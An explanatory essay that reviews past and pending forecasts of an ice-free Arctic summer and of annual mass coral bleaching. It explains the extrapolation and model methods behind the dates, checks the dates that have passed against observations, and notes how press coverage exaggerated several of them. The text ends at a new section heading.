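Sceptics of mainstream climate science object that researchers cite natural variability when the ice stops shrinking but not when it shrinks fast. In *NASA Study Finds the Arctic Melt Season Stopped Lengthening in 2010*, Rotter (2026) asks why the recent stall in the melt season's length is put down to variability while the jump in the 2000s is called a new normal. David Whitehouse similarly complains in Net Zero Watch's *Regime change for Arctic sea ice* that the ice declined for 28 years, yet scientists may call 30 years without change a temporary interruption.

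Part of the objection is wrong, because researchers did attribute much of the fast loss to natural variability, and they began doing so before the pause was clear. The 2007 comparison estimated that only about half of the loss since 1979 was forced. According to Hawkins, Kay's 2011 study suggested that up to half of the trend to 2005 was natural. Swart and colleagues rated the fast loss up to 2007 as rarer than the flat period after it. England and colleagues cite three more recent studies, which used different methods and found that natural variability was at least as important as human influence in the steep decline of the 2000s. *How unusual is the recent decade-long pause in Arctic summer sea ice retreat* (DeRepentigny, Massonnet and colleagues, 2024) describes the speed-up and the slowdown as equally puzzling, because the forcing grew steadily through both.

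September sea-ice extent fell by about 1.4 million square kilometres a decade from 1993 to 2012 and by about 0.35 million a decade from 2005 to 2024. The average of the two rates is just under 0.9 million, not far from the 0.78 million a decade that Stern gives for the whole record. That is roughly what one would expect if natural swings had sped up the loss in the first period and slowed it in the second, although the periods overlap and this calculation alone is not proof.

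The objection applies more to how people talked about the ice. After the record lows of 2007 and 2012, a few scientists forecast an ice-free summer before 2020, and headlines rarely mentioned that weather had contributed to the records. England and colleagues concede that in those years it would have taken "a rather brave person" to predict a long slowdown.

Whitehouse argued in *Arctic Ice Decline* (2015) that during the slow spell in global warming after 1998, modellers first said that pauses of eight years were normal, then accepted longer ones as they occurred. If the same happened with sea ice, scientists could use natural variability to excuse any result. Whitehouse also asked whether scientists had mistaken natural swings since 1979 for human-caused decline.

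In Kay's runs, natural variability alone never produced losses as fast as the fastest ones observed, which bears on that last question. This result depends on a model, as Whitehouse would point out, but so does any estimate of what the ice would have done without human influence. Forecasters can address the worry about excuses by stating the odds in advance and then checking how far the ice strays from them.

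### What would show the models wrong

The published odds allow such a test. The last two rows show the nearly 20% chance of a pause up to 2024 multiplied by the chances that it would then continue.

| Outcome for September ice | Chance in the models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seven years with no decline | 34% | Swart and colleagues |
| Loss as fast as in the years up to 2007 | 5% | Swart and colleagues |
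| Little change for 20 years or more | 5% | Swart and colleagues |
| Loss below 0.29 million km² a decade, 2005–2024 | nearly 20% | England and colleagues |
| The same, 2005–2029 | about 10% | calculated |
| The same, 2005–2034 | about 5% | calculated |

The 5% from Swart and the 20% from England are not directly comparable, because England's definition allows a loss of almost 0.6 million square kilometres over the 20 years.

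If the trend since 2005 is still that shallow in 2034, the chance of that outcome across the models as a group will have been about 1 in 20. That would be good evidence that the models lose ice too fast or have too little natural variability, and each further year would strengthen it. Even five flat Septembers in a row would add little on their own, since flat spells of that length are common in the model runs.

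The pause already counts against the British and Canadian models with high climate sensitivity, which never produced it, while other models produced it in about 40% of runs. England and colleagues suggest using the slowdown to judge models because modellers did not tune them to reproduce it. A model that always loses ice slowly would match the slowdown but not the years up to 2012, so a fair test needs both periods.

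The faster ice loss that follows a pause in the model runs is a weaker test. If September ice has not declined faster than its long-term rate by 2028, that could still be due to chance, because five-year trends are so erratic.

A failure in 2034 would not show whether the models' physics or their emissions scenarios were wrong. If smoke from northern fires had slowed the melting, for example, the error could lie in the scenarios rather than the physics. Researchers could check by rerunning several models with the actual fire emissions and comparing the simulated ice with observations again.

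## Forecasts of an ice-free Arctic summer

According to Wang and Overland's *How Soon Will We See a Sea-Ice-Free Summer Arctic?*, forecasts published in the years after the record low of 2007 put the first nearly ice-free Arctic summer anywhere from 2012 to late in the century. The earliest dates came from extending recent trends, and the latest came from climate models. The early dates have passed, and the ice has never shrunk below 3 million square kilometres.

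### The forecast for 2016

*The Future of Arctic Sea Ice* (Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues, 2012), a review of sea-ice modelling, gave the best-known early date for an ice-free summer. It extended a trend in ice volume and arrived at 2016, plus or minus three years. The group used volume because extent alone would miss much of the loss. In their regional model of the Arctic, the ice thinned by about 44% between 1979 and 2002, while its extent shrank by only about 16%. They also distrusted the global climate models, which reproduced the recent thinning badly.

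Their series covered October and November of each year from 1996 to 2007. The satellite estimates of volume began in 2003, so the values for the first seven autumns came entirely from the group's own model, which used observed weather as input. Jahn and colleagues nevertheless describe the series as observed volume.

The trend was a loss of 1,120 cubic kilometres a year, and in autumn 2007 slightly less than 9,000 cubic kilometres remained. The sum is simple:

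years left = volume remaining ÷ volume lost per year = 9,000 ÷ 1,120 ≈ 8

Eight years from 2007 is 2015, but Maslowski and colleagues wrote nine years and 2016, and they did not explain how they arrived at the three-year margin. They gave the trend a standard deviation of 2,353 cubic kilometres a year, about twice the trend itself. If that figure is the uncertainty in the trend, the ice could have been shrinking by almost 3,500 cubic kilometres a year or growing by more than 1,200, and if it was growing, the trend would give no ice-free date.

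The same paper gives trends for other periods. The table applies the calculation to each of them, starting from the same 9,000 cubic kilometres.

| Autumns used | Source of the volumes | Change per year (km³) | Years to lose the ice | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1996 | Model | +109 | Never | Never |
| 1979–2004 | Model | −343 | 26 | 2033 |
| 1996–2004 | Model | −1,636 | 5.5 | 2013 |
| 1996–2007 | Model and 2008 satellite estimates | −1,256 | 7 | 2014 |
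| 1996–2007 | Model and 2009 satellite estimates | −1,120 | 8 | 2015 |

Two of these trends come from the same model and end in the same year, 2004. The trend that starts in 1979 gives an ice-free date of 2033, and the one that starts in 1996 gives 2013. The second date is earlier because that trend leaves out the period from the 1980s to the mid-1990s, when the model's ice volume hardly changed.

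At zero, the line also implies open water in late autumn, because it tracks ice volume in October and November, when the ocean is already freezing again. That would be odd, since climate models project that ice will return every winter long after the first ice-free September.

Maslowski and colleagues wrote that the ice would last until about 2016 "at this rate", acknowledged high uncertainty, and called the date a lower bound for forecasts. Read literally, they claimed only that the ice would probably not vanish before then, and it didn't. As a forecast of when the ice would vanish, 2016 was too early, because the rate of loss did not last. PIOMAS, the reconstruction of ice volume that England and colleagues used, shows a loss of only about 40 cubic kilometres a year from 2010 to 2024.

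Most people saw the date without the careful wording. In December 2013 a Guardian blog post by Nafeez Ahmed was headlined as a US Navy prediction of an ice-free Arctic summer by 2016. The post described a sophisticated new Navy model and gave the impression that the date came from it. In *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years' time?*, Pidcock (2013) checked the story with Maslowski for the climate news site Carbon Brief. Maslowski replied that the team had not yet used the new model to predict an ice-free date. He said 2016 came from the older method of extending past trends and was "not 'the US Navy prediction'". A local newspaper, the Monterey County Weekly, had made the same mistake and may have been the blog's source.

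### Zwally, Gore and Wadhams

Other early dates reached the public through interviews and speeches. In December 2007 Jay Zwally, a NASA ice scientist, told the Associated Press that at the current rate the Arctic Ocean could be nearly ice-free at the end of summer by 2012. Sea ice fell to its record low that year, but 3.39 million square kilometres remained, more than three times the ice-free threshold.

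In his Nobel Prize speech in December 2007, former US vice-president Al Gore cited one estimate that the summer ice could be gone in as little as seven years and a study that gave 22 years. At the Copenhagen climate conference in December 2009, he said Maslowski had estimated a 75% chance that the Arctic would be ice-free in some summer months within five to seven years. Maslowski told The Times that he did not know how anyone had arrived at that figure.

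Gore's 2009 statement is easier to check than most because it included a probability, 75%. The period it covered ended in 2016, and the ice never came close to disappearing. One miss does not refute a 75% forecast, but the scientist he cited did not support the number. Sceptics have also misquoted Gore. A reader commenting on Climate Lab Book (2016), the blog of the climate scientist Ed Hawkins, pointed out that a 2014 Mail headline claimed Gore had predicted the Arctic "would" be ice-free by then, when he had said "could".

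Peter Wadhams, a sea-ice physicist at the University of Cambridge, was the most persistent forecaster of an early ice-free summer. Another reader of Hawkins's blog collected Wadhams's statements from the press, and Hawkins reported the last two in the table.

| Date of statement | Where | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| December 2007 | BBC | Perhaps not as early as 2013, but much earlier than 2040 |
| October 2009 | BBC | Ice-free summers within about 20 years, with much of the loss within 10 |
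| November 2011 | Telegraph | 2015 |
| August and September 2012 | BBC and Guardian | 2015 or 2016 |
| August 2013 | Financial Times | No later than 2015 |
| August 2014 | Daily Mail | Very likely less than 1 million km² of ice area by mid-September 2015 |
| June 2015 | Sea Ice Prediction Network | 0.98 million km² of extent in September 2015 |
| 2016 | Guardian | Central Arctic ice-free in 2017 or 2018 |

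Wadhams's forecast of June 2015 is the easiest to check because it gave a figure for sea-ice extent in September. He submitted it to a network that collects seasonal forecasts from many research groups. The observed extent that September was 4.6 million square kilometres, nearly five times his figure. According to Climate Lab Book, Wadhams had not published his method by 2016, so other researchers could not tell why the forecast was wrong.

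The climate scientist James Annan joked on Twitter, "Hasn't Wadhams already predicted 4 of the last 0 ice-free summers?" Hawkins answered that the predicted year seemed to move forward "at the same rate as real time". The table does not quite support this, because Wadhams kept to 2015 or 2016 for about four years and named a new date only when the old one had passed. By then he had also narrowed the forecast from the whole Arctic to its central part, where he said ships would be able to cross the North Pole. Every forecast whose date has passed was too early, and the two from 2007 and 2009 are not yet due.

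### Why the extrapolations failed

Extrapolation assumes that the causes of a recent trend will continue at the same strength. This was unlikely for the trend between the mid-1990s and 2012, because greenhouse gases and natural swings were both reducing the ice. Forecasters who fitted a line to those years treated the natural part of the loss as permanent.

The last point in a short series also strongly affects the trend line, and forecasters tended to publish just after a record low. The volume series of Maslowski and colleagues ended in 2007, when extent was at a record low. Forecasts made in the months after September 2012 had an even lower end point. Overland (2014), in *When Will the Summer Arctic Be Nearly Sea Ice-Free?*, reported that extent then rebounded from 3.4 million square kilometres in 2012 to 5.1 million in 2013. Overland still expected decline, because thick old ice recovers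 much more slowly than extent.

The same method now errs in the opposite direction. September extent is about 4.6 million square kilometres and would have to fall by 3.6 million to reach the threshold. That would take until about 2052 at the 1993 to 2012 pace of about 1.4 million a decade, or until 2072 at the satellite-record average of 0.78 million a decade. At the 2005 to 2024 pace it would take until about 2129, a date no more credible than the forecast for 2016.

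Part of the reason is physical. Sea ice thickens in winter because heat escapes from the water below, through the ice, to the cold air above. Thicker ice is a better insulator, so to a first approximation:

growth rate ∝ (water temperature − surface temperature) ÷ ice thickness

When the surface is 25 °C colder than the water and has no snow on it, ice one metre thick grows by roughly 1.5 centimetres a day, and ice two metres thick grows by half as much. Thin ice therefore regains some of its lost thickness each winter, but ice that took many years to build up cannot return in one season. The steep fall in volume came largely from the one-time loss of that old ice. Extending a straight line through those years assumes that volume will keep falling at the same rate, even though the remaining ice is mostly ice that grew the previous winter.

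Another problem with forecasts of a sudden collapse is that they fitted the idea of a tipping point, beyond which ice loss would sustain itself because dark open water absorbs more sunlight. Some simple climate models have such a tipping point, but more complex models do not, because they include the yearly cycle of sunlight and the movement of heat towards the pole, both of which stabilise the ice. If researchers remove the extra carbon dioxide in these complex models, the ice recovers within several years.

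A longer baseline does not solve the problem when the forecast extrapolates ice volume. In 2017, *Future sea ice conditions and weather forecasts in the Arctic* extrapolated the trend of the past 35 years. PIOMAS and a second method based on air temperature both suggested that complete summer melting was more likely in about ten years, or around 2027, than in twenty. With 4.60 million square kilometres of ice left at the 2026 minimum, the ten-year estimate is almost certainly too early, although the paper's looser estimate of "one or two decades" runs to 2037.

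### Objections at the time

Several scientists rejected the early dates before they passed. Mark Serreze of NSIDC told Pidcock in 2013 that an essentially ice-free summer by 2016 was "extremely unlikely". He said the Arctic had lost about 40% of its summer ice since the late 1970s, and that losing the rest in a few years would be very hard. But he agreed with Maslowski that the climate models had shortcomings, and he stood by his own statement that the summer ice might disappear as early as 2030.

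Hawkins objected in 2016 for different reasons. He supported advance predictions because they test scientists' understanding, but he wanted forecasters to publish their methods and explain their failures. He warned that climate scientists would lose their credibility if forecasters repeatedly raised false alarms.

*When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* (Overland and Wang, 2013) is the most systematic comparison of the forecasts available at the time. It sorts them into three groups and gives the forecasters nicknames, which ARCUS (2013), a consortium of US Arctic research institutions, explains.

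"Trendsetters" extended the trend in ice volume, which had fallen by about 75% since the 1980s, and forecast an ice-free summer by 2020. "Stochasters" assumed that large random losses like those of 2007 and 2012 would keep happening, and estimated that several more would reduce the ice to below 1 million square kilometres by about 2030, give or take ten years. "Modelers" used climate models, which gave a median date of about 2060 and an earliest date of about 2040.

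Overland and Wang found strengths and weaknesses in each approach, including extrapolation, and said that nobody could clearly choose between them. They also suspected that the models were losing ice too slowly, which was reasonable in 2013 because most had not matched the pace of loss in the real Arctic. They concluded that the summer Arctic would very likely be nearly ice-free before 2050, and that major loss was possible within a decade or two.

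Thirteen years later, the trendsetters' date has proved too early. The stochasters' range runs to 2040, so their forecast could still prove right, but their assumption about how often large losses happen looks weaker than it did. They based it on two large losses within six years, and September ice has not set a new record low in the fourteen years since. The modelers' dates are all still in the future.

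### The dates still ahead

The first set of dates in the table below comes from the climate models behind the 2007 IPCC report. The other rows show later researchers' attempts to narrow the range. Ice-free dates based on sea-ice area tend to be several years earlier than those based on extent.

| Published | Source | What counts as ice-free | Emissions | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Stroeve and colleagues, from IPCC models | One September, extent | Medium (A1B) | 2050 to well beyond 2100 |
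| 2009 | Wang and Overland | One September, extent | Medium and high (A1B, A2) | Median 2037, middle half of runs 2028–2048 |
| 2012 | Wang and Overland | One September, extent | High | Median 2035, range 2021–2043 |
| 2013 | IPCC | More than five Septembers in a row | High | Likely by mid-century |
| 2021 | IPCC | September area, averaged over 2081–2100 | Intermediate to very high | Likely ice-free in that period |
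| 2023 | Kim and colleagues | September area, average of the models | Low to very high | 2030s to 2050s |
| 2024 | Jahn and colleagues | One September, area | All | Possible in the 2020s or 2030s, likely by 2050 |
| 2024 | Jahn and colleagues | Most Septembers, several definitions | High | 2035–2067 |

Wang and Overland (2009), in *A sea ice free summer Arctic within 30 years?*, used only the six of 23 models that came within 20% of the observed September extent and seasonal cycle for 1980 to 1999. These six reached the September 2007 level, about 4.6 million square kilometres in a British record, at various dates later in the century. Wang and Overland ignored those dates and measured how long each run then took to fall to 1 million square kilometres. They added the median, 30 years, to 2007 to get a forecast of 2037.

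The method removes one error, the models' slow start, but it assumes that the real ice in 2007 was in the same condition as the models' ice at the same extent. If a brief natural swing had brought the real ice to that extent early, the count of years would have started too soon. Chance also produced a wide spread within one model, with ten runs of CCSM3 taking between 15 and 42 years to lose the remaining ice.

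Wang and Overland (2012), in *A sea ice free summer Arctic within 30 years*, repeated the forecast with the newer CMIP5 models. The median time to an ice-free summer was 28 years, with a range of 14 to 36, again counted from 2007.

The IPCC's 2013 report concerned when the Arctic would be reliably ice-free, and it gave no date for the first ice-free summer, which would come sooner. The 2021 report instead judged which emissions paths would leave September practically ice-free late in the century. It included the intermediate and higher paths, in which the models' average crosses the threshold around mid-century, but not the low ones.

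Kim, Min and colleagues (2023), in *Observationally-constrained projections of an ice-free Arctic even under a low emission scenario*, disagreed about the low path. They compared the observed ice area from 1979 to 2019 with model runs that included only certain influences, such as greenhouse gases or aerosols. This gave a scaling factor, the number by which the modelled response to greenhouse gases has to be multiplied to match the real one. They then applied it to the future:

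corrected ice loss = scaling factor × modelled ice loss

If the models project a loss of 2.0 million square kilometres over some future period and the correction factor is 1.3, the corrected loss is 2.6 million, and the ice reaches the threshold sooner. In the study, the average of the models showed an ice-free Arctic under a low-emissions path only after the correction, by the 2050s.

The method was tested by treating individual model runs as observations and predicting the ice in 2031 to 2050. The typical error fell from 0.95–1.39 million square kilometres to 0.71–0.88 million, which is still close to the size of the ice-free threshold. For most months, the range of plausible correction factors included 1, which means no correction. The factor came from data that ended in 2019 and included the rapid losses up to 2012, so adding more years with little change in the ice would probably reduce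 it.

Jahn and colleagues review many attempts to correct model forecasts of an ice-free Arctic summer and find that the resulting dates disagree. Correcting the models' response to greenhouse gases gives an earlier date, while correcting their response to wind patterns gives a later one. Selecting models by how much heat the ocean carries north gives a date ten years earlier than selecting them by their sea ice alone. Because the studies also use different models and definitions, Jahn and colleagues could not determine which correction is best.

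According to the review, the timing of the first ice-free September depends so much on chance that emissions hardly affect it, but they do affect how often ice-free Septembers recur. If the first occurred with global warming of 1.5 °C or less, another would probably not follow for several decades. At 2 °C one would come every two or three years, and above 3 °C almost every year. The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, industrial gases that damage the ozone layer and also warm the planet, has delayed the first ice-free September by about ten years.

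Notz and Stroeve estimated in *The Trajectory Towards a Seasonally Ice-Free Arctic Ocean* (2018) that keeping the chance of an ice-free summer below 5% in any given year would require limiting further carbon dioxide emissions to less than 500 billion tonnes. At 35 to 40 billion tonnes a year, emissions would reach that limit in the early 2030s.

News coverage emphasized the early end of these ranges. CU Boulder's *The Arctic could become ‘ice-free’ within a decade* (2024), the university's announcement of the review, began with the possibility of summer days with almost no ice "as early as the next couple of years". No such day has occurred in the two years since, but the forecast cannot be scored because it was worded as "could" and had no probability attached.

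### The first ice-free day

The first ice-free day will come before the first ice-free monthly average. In *The first ice-free day in the Arctic Ocean could occur before 2030*, Heuzé and Jahn (2024) made the first multi-model estimate of when that day could come. They kept the 11 of 29 models that best matched the observed September ice area and date of the yearly minimum, and used 366 runs under five emissions scenarios.

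For each run, the count began in the last year when the daily minimum area was at least 3.39 million square kilometres, the figure for 2023, and ended on the first day with 1 million or less. The record low extent of 2012 was also 3.39 million, but this is a coincidence, because extent and area are different measures.

| Time after conditions like those of 2023 | Runs |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 years | 9 of 366 |
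| Within 10 years | 34 of 366 |
| Within 24 years | Half |

Nine of the 366 runs, about 2.5%, were ice-free within six years. One German model supplied 205 of the runs but only two of the fast ones, which lowers the overall share. Giving each of the 11 models equal weight raises it to about 3.5%, mostly because three of the ten runs from one model were fast. The chance is small either way. Heuzé and Jahn wanted to know what such a fast loss would look like, and wrote that they were not suggesting it would happen.

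In all nine runs the ice-free day came during a rapid ice-loss event, defined as at least four years in which the smoothed September extent falls by more than 0.3 million square kilometres a year. Observed ice loss came close to that rate between 2005 and 2007, at 0.23 million square kilometres a year. The runs followed a similar course, with warm autumns and late freezing, then a warm winter and spring that left the ice thin everywhere. In six of the nine, storms broke up the remaining ice during the last summer. The ice-free period lasted 11 to 53 days.

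The present slowdown does not rule out a sudden fall. In all nine fast runs, the rapid loss followed 10 to 15 years with little or no trend, much like the real record before 2023. Across the CMIP6 models, a rapid ice-loss event is 20% more likely after ten stable years than it is in general. There would be some warning, however, because in the year of the first ice-free day, the ice area in every fast run had fallen to 3.39 million square kilometres by the end of July, about six weeks before the real ice reached that level in 2023.

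Chance mattered far more than emissions in the runs that reached an ice-free day soonest. The three quickest all followed the second-lowest emissions path. An ice-free day was possible within ten years under every path except the lowest, where the earliest came after 18 years.

CU Boulder's press release, *Countdown to an ice-free Arctic*, opened by saying that the first summer to melt practically all the ice could come as early as 2027. It added that most models predicted an ice-free day could happen within 9 to 20 years after 2023. The paper gives 7 to 20 years, but that range covers only the earliest run from each model, and a reader could easily take it for the central forecast. The median of all the runs was 24 years, or 2047, and the mean was 29 years.

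Smithsonian magazine's *The Arctic Could Have Its First Ice-Free Day* (2024) and ScienceAlert's *First Ice-Free Day in Arctic Ocean Could Arrive This Decade* both included the word "day" in their headlines. Euronews left it out of *The Arctic could be ice-free by summer 2027* (Marsden, 2024). The article explained that the study was about a single day, but its headline presented a result from one of 366 runs as a statement about the whole summer.

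### What the slowdown has done to the dates

Published ranges have hardly changed since the slowdown became clear. *Revisiting the Last Ice Area projections*, from January 2025, repeats the dates given by Jahn and colleagues. *Tara Polaris expeditions* (2026), a plan for a series of research voyages, still gives 2030 to 2050 for an ice-free late summer. Reports in July 2026 that Arctic ice was declining rapidly again, such as Speare-Cole's *Rapid decline in Arctic sea ice* (2026), concerned winter ice and did not change the September dates.

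Some of the older dates can be updated using the forecasters' own methods. Wang and Overland counted forward from 2007. September extent is now no lower than it was then, so the count can restart from 2026, which moves the median date for an ice-free summer from 2037 to 2056 and the middle half of the runs to 2047–2067. The new median is probably too late, because the method does not account for the ice being thinner and the climate warmer than in 2007. But 2037 now looks very early. For summers to be ice-free by then, September extent would have to fall by about 3.3 million square kilometres a decade, more than twice the pace of 1993 to 2012.

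Heuzé and Jahn's method restarts the count of years to the first ice-free day whenever a later minimum area exceeds 3.39 million square kilometres. The minimum extents of 2025 and 2026 were both larger than that of 2023, so the minimum area probably exceeded that threshold too. If so, the earliest run now gives 2029 instead of 2026, and the median gives 2050. The restart most affects the claim in the paper's title that the first ice-free day could occur before 2030. All nine fast runs had an ice-free day before 2030 when counted from 2023, but only one does when counted from 2026.

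Heuzé and Jahn stated in advance the rule by which their forecast date moves each time the ice recovers, and they gave the share of model runs that reached an ice-free day in each number of years. Others can therefore hold them to those odds, unlike the shifting date in Annan's joke about Wadhams. On their figures, conditions like those of 2023 lead to an ice-free day within ten years about 9% of the time, a probability that no single decade can confirm or refute.

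The forecast by Jahn and colleagues that a first ice-free September is likely by 2050 has held up better through the slowdown. It is based on sea-ice area, and one exceptional year would be enough to fulfil it. They estimate that weather like that of 2007 or 2012 could push the ice below the threshold once the average September area has fallen to about 2 million square kilometres. The typical area from 2015 to 2022 was 3.3 million. If it is still about that, it would take 17 years to reach 2 million at the long-run rate of decline of 0.78 million a decade, until about 2043. Even at two-thirds of that rate, it would get there by about 2051.

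The link between ice and emissions gives a similar date. At a loss of 2.5 square metres of ice per tonne of carbon dioxide, the ice would shrink from 3.3 million to 1 million square kilometres after about 920 billion tonnes of emissions. At 40 billion tonnes a year, that would take 23 years, until the late 2040s, without an unusual summer. Both calculations assume that the long-run rate of loss returns, as England and colleagues expect.

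*Identifying Arctic states vulnerable to rapid ice loss* (2026) uses a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to find the conditions that tend to come before a sudden fall in sea ice.

People may dispute whether an ice-free September has arrived, because the two standard satellite estimates of September ice area differ by more than the ice-free threshold. One could show an ice-free Arctic while the other showed twice the threshold area. Jahn and colleagues therefore want scientists to agree beforehand on which measure to use, saying that "deciding on these criteria ahead of reaching ice free conditions is prudent" (quoted in Radio Canada International, *Arctic could be consistently ice-free as early as 2035*, 2024).

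## Forecasts of mass coral bleaching

Forecasts of coral bleaching work much like forecasts of an ice-free summer. A climate model projects sea temperature, and the forecaster reports when it passes a threshold. Most reefs have already bleached at least once, so the forecasts mainly concern when bleaching will happen every year. Reefs could not recover between annual bleachings. Even the fastest-growing corals take 10 to 15 years to recover fully, according to Hughes, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial and temporal patterns of mass bleaching of corals in the Anthropocene*.

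### From sea temperature to a date

A clear account of the method comes from van Hooidonk, Maynard and colleagues (2016), in *Local-scale projections of coral reef futures and implications of the Paris Agreement*. They estimated when each of the world's reefs would begin to face severe heat every year, in these steps:

1. Take monthly sea temperatures from a set of climate models, 33 of them for the highest emissions path.
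2. Correct each model at each reef. A model may run a degree too warm there, so the researchers replaced its average and its seasonal cycle with satellite observations and kept only its changes over time.
3. Find the reef's usual temperature in its hottest month, from observations between 1982 and 2008.
4. For each future year, add up how far the sea exceeds that figure over three consecutive months, and multiply by 4.35, the number of weeks in a month. This gives degree heating weeks.
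5. Count the year as severe if the total is above 8 °C-weeks, the level linked with the death of heat-sensitive corals.
6. Find the first decade in which all ten years are severe. The forecast date is the first year of that decade.

Take an imaginary reef where the hottest month is usually 28.8 °C. In the summer of 2037 the corrected model gives 29.2, 29.5 and 29.3 °C for the three hottest months. The heat stress is:

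(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.5) × 4.35 = 7.0 °C-weeks

That is below 8, so 2037 doesn't count. The model's other summers might look like this:

| Summer | Heat stress (°C-weeks) | Severe? |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 9.1 | Yes |
| 2037 | 7.0 | No |
| 2038 | 10.0 | Yes |
| 2039 | 12.2 | Yes |
| 2040 | 9.6 | Yes |
| 2041 | 6.5 | No |
| 2042 to 2051 | 8.4 to 15.0 | Yes, every year |

The forecast date for this reef is 2042. The date depends on the mildest summers, so the reef would be in serious trouble well before then, with severe heat in four of the previous six years. Nobody could confirm the date until 2051, but one mild summer after 2042 would refute it.

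The calculation counts every fraction of a degree above the peak, whereas NOAA Coral Reef Watch's satellite measure leaves out anything less than 1 °C above it. Three months at a steady 0.7 °C above the peak would score 9.1 in the forecast and zero in the satellite record. The gap will be smaller in practice because sea temperatures vary from day to day, and a month that averages 0.7 °C above the peak will include some days more than 1 °C above it. Still, checking a forecast against the published satellite figures means comparing two slightly different measures.

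The method also assumes that corals do not become more tolerant of heat.

### Hoegh-Guldberg's forecast of 1999

The best-known early forecast, by the marine biologist Ove Hoegh-Guldberg (1999), used a simpler threshold, a single temperature for each site. Observers had reported bleaching around Tahiti in 1983, 1986, 1991, 1994, 1996 and 1998, and each time the sea had risen above 29.2 °C, so he used that temperature as Tahiti's threshold. He set thresholds for six other sites in the same way. The thresholds ranged from 28.3 °C at Rarotonga in the Cook Islands and on the southern Great Barrier Reef to 30.2 °C at Phuket in Thailand.

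He then took four runs from three climate models, two German and one Australian. One German model ran twice, with and without the cooling effect of aerosols. All four runs followed the mid-range IS92a scenario, in which carbon dioxide doubles from its 1975 level by 2100. After subtracting the difference between modelled and observed temperatures, he counted how many times per decade each run passed a site's threshold. The correction for Tahiti's summers ranged from 0.03 °C to 1.3 °C, and the larger figure was about as much as the tropical seas were expected to warm in a century.

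The paper forecast that bleaching events as severe as the one in 1998, then the worst on record, were "likely to become commonplace within 20 years". Bleaching would occur every year by 2020 in south-east Asia, the Caribbean and the Great Barrier Reef, and by 2050 in most oceans. Its frequency would rise fastest in the Caribbean and slowest in the central Pacific. In 30 to 50 years, ordinary summers would be hot enough to bleach corals without El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that recurs every few years and heats much of the tropics.

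*Climate change set to devastate world's coral reefs in 30 years*, a press release from the same year announcing a report by Hoegh-Guldberg, went further. It forecast that most of the Great Barrier Reef would be dead in around 30 years unless the projected warming stopped. This forecast of coral death by around 2029 needs to be checked against surveys of living coral.

Bleaching thresholds had already worked in a short-range test. On 10 February 1998, NOAA scientist A. E. Strong emailed reef researchers that satellite temperatures suggested bleaching might have begun on the southern Great Barrier Reef. The first reports of bleaching arrived four days later, and by mid-March surveys had found it on inshore reefs along the whole length of the system. Strong used measured temperatures, but a forecast for 2020 also needs the climate model to predict the temperature correctly.

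### The forecasts that followed

In 1998 hot water killed more than 90% of the shallow corals on most reefs in the Indian Ocean. Sheppard (2003), in *Predicted recurrences of mass coral mortality in the Indian Ocean*, estimated when the same heat would return to 33 of the sites. Because model temperatures often do not continue smoothly from the measured record, he rescaled them to fit. He forecast that by some time between 2010 and 2025, reefs between 10 and 15 degrees south would reach lethal temperatures every five years, and that reefs farther north and south would do so later.

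The press again overstated the forecast. TravelMole's *Indian Ocean coral in danger* (2003), relaying a newspaper report, said the reefs were in severe danger of disappearing completely within 20 years. Sheppard's dates were for when the heat would return, and he pointed out that corals that adjusted to it might last much longer.

Donner and colleagues (2005) extended the approach to thousands of reefs. They adapted NOAA's heat-stress method to two climate models, one that warms a little for a given rise in greenhouse gases and one that warms a lot, and tested it on the years 1985 to 2002. They projected that most reefs would bleach every year or every two years within 30 to 50 years (by 2035 to 2055) unless corals became more tolerant of heat. Reef Resilience Network's *Global Assessment of Coral Bleaching and Required Rates of Adaptation Under Climate Change* (2014) gives the required increase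 in tolerance as 0.5 to 1 °C over that time.

The IPCC (2007) summarised these studies cautiously, writing that bleaching would recur more often than reefs could sustain, perhaps almost annually on some reefs in the next few decades. The qualifiers "perhaps" and "some" mean that hardly any outcome could contradict this forecast.

Later forecasts are much more specific. Van Hooidonk and colleagues projected when each four-kilometre-wide patch of reef would begin to have severe heat every year. The average date is 2043 on the highest emissions path and 2054 on a moderate one. About 5% of patches have dates at least ten years before 2043, and 11% have dates more than ten years after it. On the northern Great Barrier Reef, offshore reefs would reach yearly severe heat 15 to 25 years before reefs near the coast.

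When the same group repeated the work with the newer CMIP6 models in a report for the United Nations, the average date under the highest emissions moved from 2043 to 2034. University of Miami's *New report projects severe coral bleaching globally in this century* (2020) interpreted this as a sign that the older models had underestimated the near-term threat. That may be right, but the sea-ice comparisons found that some CMIP6 models warm too fast. The date is uncertain by at least nine years, since changing the models moved it that far.

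### Four global events

NOAA declares a global bleaching event when mass bleaching occurs in the Atlantic, Pacific and Indian oceans at about the same time. There have been four. GCRMN's *The most intense global coral bleaching event on record has likely ended* (2026), from a worldwide network of reef monitors, gives the share of the world's reefs that experienced enough heat to cause bleaching in each:

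| Global event | Reefs under bleaching-level heat |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 21% |
| 2010 | 37% |
| 2014–2017 | 68% |
| 2023–2025 | 84% |

NOAA Coral Reef Watch's *Current Global Bleaching* (2026) reports that the fourth global bleaching event has probably ended. Bleaching-level heat reached about 84.4% of reef area between January 2023 and September 2025, and observers documented mass bleaching in at least 83 countries and territories. NOAA did not announce the end until June 2026, after a southern summer with no reports of widespread bleaching.

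These figures show how far the heat spread, but the forecasts are about how often it returns to the same reef. The best evidence on that comes from Hughes and colleagues, who reconstructed the bleaching history of 100 reef locations in 54 countries from 1980 to 2016. They found 300 severe episodes, in which more than 30% of corals bleached across tens to hundreds of kilometres, and 312 milder ones. The chance that a location would bleach severely in a given year rose from about 4% in the early 1980s, or once in 27 years, to 17% by 2016, or once in 5.9 years. Only six of the 100 locations had not bleached severely at any point in the record.

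The risk grew by about 4.3% a year. If it had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 26% in 2026, or roughly one year in four. The newest global assessment found similar results. Major bleaching used to occur about once a decade but has occurred every five to six years since 2010, according to Xinhua's *Marine heatwaves leave coral reefs less time to recover* (2026).

The Great Barrier Reef had mass bleaching in 1998, 2002, 2016, 2017, 2020, 2022, 2024 and 2025, with the 2025 event concentrated in the north. There were two events in the 18 summers from 1998 to 2015 and six in the ten from 2016 to 2025. Only 9% of its individual reefs came through the first three events without bleaching.

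### Counting bleaching when more people are looking

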